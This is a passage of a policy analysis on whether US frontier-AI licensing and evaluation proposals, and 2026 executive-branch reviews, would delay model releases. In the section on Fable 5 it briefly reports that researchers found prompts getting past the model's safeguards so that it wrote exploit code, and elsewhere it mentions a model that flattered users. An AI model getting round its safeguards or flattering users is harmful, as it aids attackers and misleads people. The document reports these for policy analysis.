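Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The best-known estimates, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, suggest that few models had exceeded the bill's compute threshold when the senators introduced it.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Multiple of the bill's line | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
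| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.21 | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 | Speculative |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | High precision |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10^26 | about 5 | Significant uncertainty |

GPT-4, the 2023 framework's example of a model that needed oversight, used about a fifth of the 2025 bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though its estimate for that model relies on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI called "often vague". Epoch AI estimated that the run cost about $490 million. At the same cost per operation, a run that just reached 10^26 would have cost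 roughly $100 million.

The table may place two models on the wrong side of the threshold. Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the threshold. Epoch's estimates of compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an underestimate of that size would put GPT-4.5 over the threshold.

Training compute is even harder to estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, whose weights their developers keep private. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) noted that the exact figures for most frontier models are often proprietary. Benchmark scores no longer help much either. Epoch does not use them to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because part of these models' performance comes from the extra computation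 they do to work through a problem at length before answering.

A better model may not have used more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training, the further training that follows the main run. If that is right, and the estimate for GPT-4.5 is roughly right, the bill would not have covered OpenAI's flagship model on the day Hawley introduced it. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, but predicted only that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, which could still leave it below the bill's 10^26 threshold.

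The Department of Energy would also have trouble determining which developers the bill covers. It could demand detailed information about training from a covered developer, but coverage depends on a number that may appear only in the developer's records. The bill does not require companies just below the threshold to report anything. In practice, developers would decide for themselves whether they had crossed it, and the department would have to notice any mistakes.

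The number of covered models would probably grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If Congress had passed the bill in late 2025, the program would have run until late 2032. By then the threshold might have covered many models far behind the frontier, and changing it would have required a new act of Congress. On the broader reading of "participate", each of those models would have had to wait in the same line for testing.

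### Later training and distillation

The operation count also depends on which stages of training it includes. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the main training run and 3 × 10^25 in post-training. Each stage is below the threshold, but together they exceed it. If the developer released the model after the first stage and updated it after the second, it could become a covered system while already on sale.

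*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) compared the European Union's AI Act with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The European law counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialized set of data) and the generation of synthetic training data. The executive order used the same 10^26 threshold as the 2025 bill but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

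The 2025 bill also does not specify whether compute used after the main training run counts toward the threshold. "Trained using" most naturally covers all of a model's training, and the bill includes developers who "substantially modify" a system, which suggests that a modified version of a covered model is still covered. But a developer whose main run fell just under the threshold would have good reason to argue that only that run counts. This mattered less when post-training used little compute. According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently took about 100 times as much compute in the main run as in post-training, but developers have since expanded post-training very quickly.

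A stage-by-stage count is perfectly practical. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows the European guidelines and calculates each stage's compute as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed actually used. One stage used 128 chips for 339,984 seconds, almost four days, at a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 and 85 percent utilization, which comes to about 8.3 × 10^22 operations. The report even counts 32 additional chips that ran another model to score answers during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good answers. The bill has no comparable instructions, so two developers could do identical work and report different totals.

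Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a bigger discrepancy. Suppose the large model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, generating its outputs took another 2 × 10^25, and training the small model on them took 2 × 10^25 more. Counting only the small model's own training gives 2 × 10^25. Adding the operations used to generate the data, as the European law does, gives 4 × 10^25. Including the large model's training brings the total to 5.4 × 10^26, more than five times the bill's threshold. Epoch AI also asked whether the larger model's training should count, but left the question open. The bill's definition of "computing power" adds to the uncertainty because it includes resources used to "deploy, and run" models as well as to train them.

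A developer could exploit this by training a very large model for internal use and selling only a smaller one distilled from it. The ban would then apply to the smaller model only if the department counted some of the larger model's compute. The developer would still have to participate in the program if it had built the larger model for commercial use, but it could argue that it had not.

### The two designs compared

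The 2023 framework is stricter in principle, but it omits most of the details that determine how much delay it would cause. The 2025 bill supplies many of those details but does not include the power to refuse approval.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10^26 operations for commercial use |
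| When | Not specified; the license could come before training or before release | Duties can begin with the first steps toward a training run; the ban applies to deployment |
| What the developer must show | Programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting | Participation in the evaluation program, plus code, data, weights and other information on request; no required test result |
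| Who decides | A new independent oversight body, by a standard that Congress would still have to write | No official approves releases; the Secretary of Energy requests materials, and the bill does not specify who determines that a developer is out of compliance |
| Sanction | Refusal or loss of the license, by implication; no fine specified | No deployment while out of compliance, and a fine of at least $1 million a day with no ceiling |

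## Who expects delay, who does not, and why

Much of the argument over delay is about AI licensing or regulation in general, not these two proposals. Free-market groups expect the proposals to hold back American AI and consider that a serious drawback. Some advocates of AI safety would accept delay to have dangerous models checked. Others expect little delay from the 2025 bill, which Hawley has called modest, and some of them want a stronger law for that reason.

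### Delay as a serious cost

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked the 2023 framework within days of its announcement, accusing the senators in his essay's title of escalating a "War on Computation". In a post on The Technology Liberation Front (2023), a blog opposed to technology regulation, he argued that policymakers were trading a hypothetical danger, powerful AI, for a real one, "authoritarian govt control over computation/science". He worried more about government control of computing than about how long a review takes. This concern applies most clearly to a license for training, which the framework neither requires nor rules out.

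The R Street Institute's *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?* called the framework the most extreme of the AI proposals then circulating in Congress. It preferred a 2023 bill from Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Under that bill, developers of AI for critical uses such as infrastructure and criminal justice would certify their own compliance and give the Department of Commerce a risk assessment 30 days before release. R Street liked that the bill created no new agency or formal license. But the bill also let the department bar noncompliant developers from deploying their systems. R Street therefore did not treat such a ban, which the 2025 bill also contains, as reason enough to reject a proposal. It did worry that officials might read the Thune–Klobuchar bill too broadly and turn the department into a "de facto licensing regulator".

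Critics of the 2025 bill have used similar language. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes Dean Ball, a former technology adviser to the Trump administration, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The libertarian magazine added that the time and money developers would spend making their tools safe could otherwise help the United States keep its lead. It also said the bill required "testing and approval", although the text has no approval step.

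Ball's phrase also goes further than the bill's text, which would not let officials veto a release because of a bad test result. But a wait with no deadline can do the same damage as a veto. If a rival is going to release a better model in four months, a developer that has to wait 120 days for the Department of Energy loses most of what its own model would have earned. The bill would allow such a wait on the broader reading of "participate", which requires the tests to finish before release. On the narrower reading, officials could cause one only by continuing to ask for more material.

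This power would matter most if officials used it against companies they disliked. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's model for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then banned federal agencies from contracting with Anthropic, and the Defense Secretary ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*. An administration in a similar dispute could ask one developer for all its training data a week before a launch and ask its rival for only a short summary. The 2025 bill calls for standardized testing but does not require the Energy Secretary to make the same requests of every company.

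The Anthropic dispute can be used to argue either side, because officials punished the company without any licensing or evaluation law. The 2025 bill would have added to the leverage the government already had over developers. It relied on the Secretary of Energy, a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss. The 2023 framework called for an independent oversight body, which would have put the regulator slightly further from White House control.

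Official power can also cause delay by making developers cautious. After the administration forced Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two models, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warned that unexplained use of export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. They were not discussing either of the senators' proposals, but the same thing could happen under any law that gives officials wide discretion. A developer might hold a model back for a month to avoid provoking the regulator, and that month would not appear in records of review times.

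The 2025 bill would not authorize the Department of Energy to nationalize AI technology, although Reason's 2026 article claimed the department could do so if it judged dangerous incidents probable enough. The Senate text only tells the department's program to "develop proposed options" for government oversight, which could include nationalization only if superintelligence seems likely. The department would need separate legal authority to take over a company. It is reasonable to object that investors might pay less for a developer if the government had drafted plans to nationalize it, but this would delay a model only if the developer then lacked the money for its next training run.

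### China, small companies and learning from users

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Commerce Committee, where the 2025 bill is pending. His arguments about delay have mostly been about AI regulation in general. He opened a hearing in May 2025 by arguing that European-style rules would make the United States lose its race with China (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2025). He said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He credited technology and shale gas for nearly all of this growth.

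The comparison with Europe is very weak evidence about the effects of testing frontier models. The European Union's AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, so it cannot explain a gap that opened over three decades, and shale gas has nothing to do with software rules. Cruz's argument about China is stronger without the European history. If American developers have to wait and Chinese developers do not, foreign customers may adopt Chinese models in the meantime, and some may not switch back. How much this matters depends on the length of the wait and the size of the American lead. A ten-day delay would hardly affect the race, but a six-month delay for every model could.

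Cruz had also accused large AI companies of exaggerating the technology's dangers so that Congress would protect them from competition. In July 2024 remarks reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he called this regulatory capture and predicted that it would drive innovation to China. His warning fits the 2023 framework fairly well, because the framework's four required programs would be hardest on new companies. It fits the 2025 bill less well, because a training run at the bill's threshold costs roughly $100 million and few start-ups would reach it on their own. However, a small company that heavily retrains a large published model could face the same duties and daily fine as OpenAI.

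In May 2025, two years after endorsing licensing, Sam Altman told senators that requiring the government's prior approval of models would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported. He was answering a leading question. According to an automatic transcript on Coconote, the senator asked what would happen if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, but the EU's law does not make developers of general-purpose models wait for a government's approval. Altman's answer counts against the 2023 framework if its license would have worked as a permit for each model. It counts much less against the 2025 bill, which came more than four months later and does not require approval.

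The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted that the vague duty of care in a 2026 draft bill by Senator Blackburn would make developers "serially delay deployment" while China moved ahead. A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm. Cato argued that developers cannot find every fault before release, so they test a model, release it, and repair the faults that appear. For example, OpenAI once released a model that flattered its users too much and fixed it after users complained.

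Cato was criticizing that duty of care, which the 2025 bill does not contain, but its point about learning from users applies to any wait before release. The 2025 bill could make the problem worse, because it counts all access outside the developer's custody as deployment. On the broader reading, a developer waiting for the department could not let a few hundred outside users test the model for faults. But the argument works best for faults that do little harm before someone notices them, such as a chatbot's flattery, which a company can correct within days. It is weaker when a release gives out instructions for making a pathogen or the model's weights, because the company cannot take them back.

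Blackburn's draft also included the 2025 bill's language on testing by the Department of Energy. In *Trump’s AI plan clears the field — then occupies it*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, objected to that testing, among other new federal powers, so it comes close to criticizing the evaluation program itself. The institute warned that rules which start with a light touch are "already positioned for expansion", and it would prefer a law that mostly prohibits the federal government from regulating AI. On that view, even an evaluation that delays nothing is objectionable, because Congress might add to it later.

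In September 2026 Cruz joined Thune and Klobuchar in talks on a new bill. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Negotiators were also debating how to involve federal courts if the government wanted to block a release, a power the 2025 bill does not provide. Cruz's participation does not show that he supports such a power, because the talks also covered a ban on states enforcing their own laws on some AI risks, which he has long wanted and might accept as part of a trade. Many Republicans remain opposed to new rules. Another AI safety bill, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, failed to advance after a Republican objection, according to Belmore's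 *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (1 October 2026).

### Delay as a purpose or an acceptable price

The 2025 bill's sponsors have not presented delay as a goal, though Blumenthal's complaint about rushed products suggests that he would not mind if companies took longer. In his office's statement, Senator Hawley emphasized that Congress and the public would be "better informed about potential risks". At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk. He wanted companies to stop talking about the end of the world and take responsibility for the harm their products do.

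Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill on similar grounds. Its president, Brad Carson, said that if AI can really surpass human intelligence, Congress has to "get serious about federal oversight". The group's support shows that it considers the bill worth its burdens, but it did not predict how long compliance would take or argue that a delay would be good in itself.

A post on the bill from MIRI, which gives its author's personal view, comes closest to endorsing delay. The author hoped the bill would set a "precedent for imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary". An opponent could reasonably quote this as proof that some of the bill's supporters want to slow AI down. But the author also wrote that the bill alone would not prevent the premature development of superintelligence. In the author's plan, most of the delay would come from stronger limits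 and agreements with other countries, which the government could pursue using the expertise and credibility it gained from the evaluation program.

Other supporters of checks before release have argued for licensing in general. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, concluded that licensing and certification "could prevent the deployment of dangerous models", which it treated as the purpose of such a system. It also warned lawmakers to choose rules that courts will uphold, and examined likely challenges under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. A successful challenge could leave a licensing law with no effect on release dates.

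The best case for accepting a delay compares its cost with the harm it might prevent. Waiting is worth the price if

p × r × H > d × v

where p is the probability that the model has a serious hidden danger, r is the chance that the review leads to a repair before release, H is the harm the danger would otherwise cause, d is the number of days of delay, and v is the value of having the model one day earlier.

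Suppose each day is worth $10 million, so a 60-day delay costs $600 million. If a hidden danger would do $100 billion of damage and the review has a 50 percent chance of getting it fixed, the delay is worthwhile whenever the probability p of such a danger is above 1.2 percent. These numbers are invented, and people who disagree about licensing would disagree about nearly all of them. Opponents would also count falling behind China as a cost of delay. But the calculation shows why someone who takes catastrophic risks seriously can support a long wait even if most models turn out to be safe.

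This argument has a weakness as a defense of the 2025 bill. Under a license, an authority could insist on a repair, but under the 2025 bill the value of r would depend on whether the developer chose to act on the department's report. Under the broader reading of "participate", the public might wait 60 days and still get a dangerous model.

Public alarm grew in September 2026, when several leaders of large AI companies called for slower development. The two sponsors then wrote to congressional leaders that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer", as Solender reported. The executives made slowing down a more respectable position, but they did not endorse either proposal. Amodei had earlier asked Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and plans for reducing risk before release, but he was not endorsing the 2025 bill, as Biometric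 Update noted.

House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the alarm by telling CNN that Congress should not "smother American innovation". He and Trump rejected burdensome regulation in general, and neither distinguished between a law that lets officials block a model's release and one that only lets them test it.

### Little delay

"It's pretty modest, our bill is, honestly," Hawley said in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. He said the country needed something to make sure it was tracking the national security risks. A sponsor has reason to make his bill sound mild while seeking votes, but Hawley's description fits the program's stated purpose of gathering data for Congress.

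FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* said that AI systems would be "sidelined" until their developers had shown that the product complied with the program. Readers who relied on such press coverage would naturally expect long delays, although the 2025 bill sets no standard for the product itself.

Government tests may also cause no delay if they run alongside the developer's own. In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI began releasing its Astra model, Altman said that the administration had reviewed it in what he called a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He stressed that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

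This is very different from "disastrous", but the two statements are compatible because in 2025 he was answering a question about compulsory government approval, and in 2026 he was describing a review that OpenAI could have refused. A company in a voluntary program can stop waiting when the wait becomes expensive, so it has little reason to complain about delay. OpenAI also has reason to be polite about officials whose goodwill it needs. The Astra review shows that a leading developer can fit government testing into its preparations, but not that a compulsory program with no deadline would be equally convenient.

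The argument that the 2023 framework would have caused little delay holds only if the license was for companies, so that a developer could get it once, well before its next model. Large companies would find this easy, which is one reason critics suspected them of favoring licensing. The argument fails if Congress required a permit for each model, or if the oversight body could suspend a company's license while it investigated a new model.

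People who want stronger law can agree that the 2025 bill would cause little delay and see that as a flaw. MIRI's author wanted earlier disclosure, and also wanted the plan for permanent oversight to cover superintelligence projects in other countries. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, discussing AI policy in general, has argued that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough". He wants developers to report harmful incidents after release so that the government can respond. The 2023 framework would have made such reporting a condition of the license, but the 2025 bill does not include it. Hawley has turned to a separate proposal that would make companies liable for what their AI agents do.

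Coyle agreed that the bill grants no regulatory authority, but he thought its de facto regulatory scheme was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort", noting that nothing in the bill would prohibit the department from regulating. That is weak evidence, because a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so the department could not start refusing releases without a further law. His prediction is more plausible if it means that Congress would pass such a law, since Congress would receive the department's recommendations every year.

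### Where the views part

How much delay people expect depends on whether they think the government can refuse a release and how long they think it would take to decide. Ball's "veto point" and the argument about China both depend on a long wait or a real chance of refusal. Supporters of licensing also assume that refusal is possible, since otherwise a dangerous model would reach the public anyway. People who expect little delay assume that officials will finish within the time developers already spend on their own tests, or that developers will not have to wait for them. The wording of the two proposals answers only part of this. The rest depends on how quickly government testers work and whether officials with no formal veto can still get a company to hold a model back.

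How much a check at release would delay frontier AI depends heavily on whether it also delays training. If the check holds up every release by 60 days while training continues on schedule, the sixth generation of models comes out 60 days late, just like the first. If each wait also pushes the next training run back by 60 days, the delays add up, and the sixth generation is 360 days late. Cruz's fear of losing the race to China is much more convincing in the second case. So is the hope that a check at release would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence, because in the first case a developer can build the more dangerous model in-house while its predecessor waits for review.

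*Would evaluation turn into licensing?* The Competitive Enterprise Institute fears that federal testing will grow into something stricter, an outcome MIRI's author hopes for. Both can point to the 2025 bill's required plan for permanent oversight, which must recommend "certification procedures" and "licensing requirements" based on the test results. Hawley's description of the bill as modest is accurate for its first year, but whether it would stay accurate depends on what a later Congress did with the plan.

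## How long government testing takes and whether it can stop a release

Neither proposal has taken effect, so the best evidence about review times comes from 2026, when the US government began reviewing frontier models before release without a new law. Within a month of an executive order on the subject, officials had driven one leading model off the market and persuaded a rival company to hold back the public launch of another.

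### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off the signing of an earlier version on 21 May because he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, as PBS reported.

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before it planned to release the model to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners.

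Whether the order covers a model depends on the model's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The agencies were to build a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered. A developer may therefore have to wait until it has a model to test and then ask whether the order covers it, which it would not have to do under the 2025 bill's compute threshold. The order would apparently not cover a model that was good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking, even if its developer had used enough compute for the bill to cover it.

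The 30 days end on the date the developer has chosen for giving trusted partners the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden told developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the access period.

The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the limit fell from 90 days to 30, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The final limit seems to be based more on what companies would tolerate than on how long a thorough test takes.

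According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the review compulsory. The signed order instead states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) interprets this as a firm rejection of an "FDA for AI", but notes that the same section creates the benchmark a compulsory system would need.

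On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalized the framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Two days later, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

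According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large companies have seen the framework, but the White House left most open-source developers out of the preview. A developer that has not read the rules cannot plan a launch around them, so a review may delay a small company when a large one has already scheduled time for it.

### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

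Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems.

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department had used its power over exports to require US permission before any foreign national could use either model, Ghaffary and Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, Fortune (2026) noted. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

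Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic considered this minor and reported that at least eight other models, some of them much weaker, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests.

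On 26 June the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

So the government caused the suspension directly. Its reasons are less certain, because most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had reason to describe the fault as small. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published its directive, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The Brennan Center raised the possibility that Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon had played a part, but the administration's allies denied this.

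The US government helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. But the Commerce Department acted three days after release, when it learned of a new weakness. A developer may therefore lose its market even after cooperating with an evaluation that found nothing alarming.

The episode also suggests that the 2025 bill might stop a release even though it contains no power to refuse one. If the Department of Energy found that a model could help attackers, it could pass its report to the Commerce Department, which might impose export controls. It is uncertain whether courts would allow this. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the Anthropic directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind, and Ghaffary and Eastland reported that the directive had raised questions about whether export law can regulate access to a model.

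Export controls are also a clumsy substitute for a license. They restrict foreigners' access, and Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign. A company that had verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans while it negotiated.

### The 13-day wait for GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. The company said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that there were about 20 of them.

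The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, then tested the model further. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. On 7 July Axios reported that the department had approved a broad launch, though Reuters could not immediately verify this (Business Standard, *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model*). OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*).

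The release was therefore delayed by 13 days for the public and not at all for the 20 partners. This measurement is unusually good because Altman disclosed the original plan, writing that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on".

The 13-day figure could still be too high or too low. OpenAI had planned to continue its own tests during the preview, and if those tests found faults, it spent some of the 13 days on repairs it might have made anyway. But OpenAI had also shown officials its plans and the model's abilities before 26 June. If those meetings had already delayed the launch, the government caused more than 13 days of delay.

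The finished framework caused neither delay, since it did not exist until August. Reddy wrote in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government had used the "voluntary" system to shape the release terms of both models. But the government used export law for Fable 5, and the release of GPT-5.6 did not follow the sequence in the order, because partners got the model while CAISI was still testing it. There appear to be no public reports of the finished framework delaying a release. The administration reviewed OpenAI's Astra in September, and the model came out after what Altman called a productive process.

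### How many days testers have had

Besides CAISI, the main government tester of frontier models is the UK AI Security Institute. It has no legal power to demand a model or block its release, so it depends on developers' consent.

Both governments tested Fable 5 before its launch, but Anthropic did not give the number of days in its statement. It said only that the testing took place "in the weeks leading up to the launch" and that the company, the two governments and several private organizations spent thousands of hours on it in total. The calendar time depends on how many people did the work. At 40 hours a week each, ten people would need seven and a half weeks for 3,000 hours of testing, while 40 people would need less than two.

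CAISI's later work on Fable 5 is easier to date. Anthropic began on the new classifier after the government's order of 12 June and reported on 30 June that CAISI had tested it. Building and testing the classifier therefore took less than 18 days in total.

| Case | What government testers did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, before launch | The US government and the UK institute attacked its safeguards | "Weeks"; no number of days given |
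| Fable 5, during the suspension | CAISI tested the improved safeguards | Less than 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, during the preview | CAISI carried out additional tests | About 11 days until the reported approval |

These cases show that government testers can answer a narrow question in two or three weeks when the developer badly wants them to finish. They are weaker evidence about the evaluation program in the 2025 bill, which would have to examine many more dangers than hacking.

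A short test is also more likely to miss something. If testers find no way around a safeguard in ten days, a determined attacker may still find one in sixty days. In one small example, Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5 safeguards that had survived thousands of hours of attacks.

British testing may also become harder to arrange. In October, Conner asked whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute might get American models only after their release. That could save developers some work, but it would remove a second group of testers who might catch what the first missed.

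### Licensing in all but name

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has argued that the administration now runs a licensing system without admitting it. He made the full argument in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written after the administration finalized the framework. He then wrote an October article for Lawfare with the phrase "de facto" licensing in its title.

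Conner accepted that no single step created a license and based his case on the sequence of events. The government signed an order promising not to require licenses, then took Anthropic's newest models off the market ten days later. When it next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic and agreed. The government later gave OpenAI a "green light" for the full launch. After that, Conner argued, every developer would treat the government's requests as conditions of release.

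Some people on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, described the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The government's own wording supported this description. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

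The law does not require approval before release, and the order expressly disclaims any such requirement. A person familiar with the finished framework described it to Axios as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". The Brennan Center observed that a developer could apparently release a model even if the 30 days ran out before the tests were done, or if officials and the developer disagreed about a fix.

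That interpretation of the order is correct, but Conner better explains the events of June and July. OpenAI had a legal right to launch on 26 June, but it could see that a competitor's best models had been offline for two weeks, with no date for their return. Waiting thirteen days was an easy way to avoid the same treatment. The Brennan Center made a similar point about the legal and financial risks of defying the government, and a source told Axios that the framework relied on companies that wanted to be in the government's "good graces".

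Calling this arrangement "licensing" overstates the protection it gives companies. A licensed company has a document showing that it met a standard, and it can usually appeal if an official withdraws that document. Anthropic had neither a published standard to meet nor an obvious place to appeal. It is also unclear how much pressure the government would apply to a company that refused, because no developer has publicly released a model over the administration's objection since the order.

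In 2023, an opponent could compare a license with a market in which developers released models whenever they liked. By the summer of 2026, a developer might wait for the government even without a statute, so the comparison changes for both of the senators' proposals. A law with public criteria and a deadline could conceivably shorten the wait. Anthropic asked for something like such a law on the day of its suspension, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. OpenAI was less welcoming and warned that oversight like the GPT-5.6 restriction "should not become the long-term default", as NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

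### Staff, money and classified computers

The order provides no money, and agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". The 2025 bill also provides no money. Neither text specifies a number of testers or an amount of computing power.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, not to be confused with CAISI) is one of the agencies responsible for the order's benchmark. It lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration, the Brennan Center reported. The White House also proposed to cut its budget by a further $700 million. The NSA escaped steep cuts but lost its leadership in a purge in 2025. This is a reason to expect trouble with the order, but only indirect evidence about the Department of Energy.

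CAISI reviewed GPT-5.6 quickly partly because the model's developer flew in its own experts. Anthropic has since promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and to provide a "significant compute allocation" for their tests. Such help makes reviews faster but less independent, because an office that runs its tests on a developer's computers may be reluctant to disagree with that developer. A small company could not offer the same help, so its review would probably take longer.

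The Department of Energy already has classified computers and people with security clearances, because three of its national laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) work on nuclear weapons. That is an advantage because a tester cannot type a secret question about weapon design into a company's public chatbot. The developer has to either deliver its weights to a classified machine or build a separate copy of its service inside a secure facility.

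A basic test needs little hardware. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, enough to run one copy. Tests in which hundreds of agents work for days would need far more, and the laboratories would have to take that capacity from other projects or buy it. Engineers would also have to adapt each new model to the laboratory's machines.

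People are likely to be scarcer than chips. Suppose that a full assessment takes 3,000 hours, which is within the range of the work on Fable 5's safeguards, and that a tester works 1,800 hours a year. Testing 30 models a year would then take

30 × 3,000 / 1,800 = 50 full-time testers

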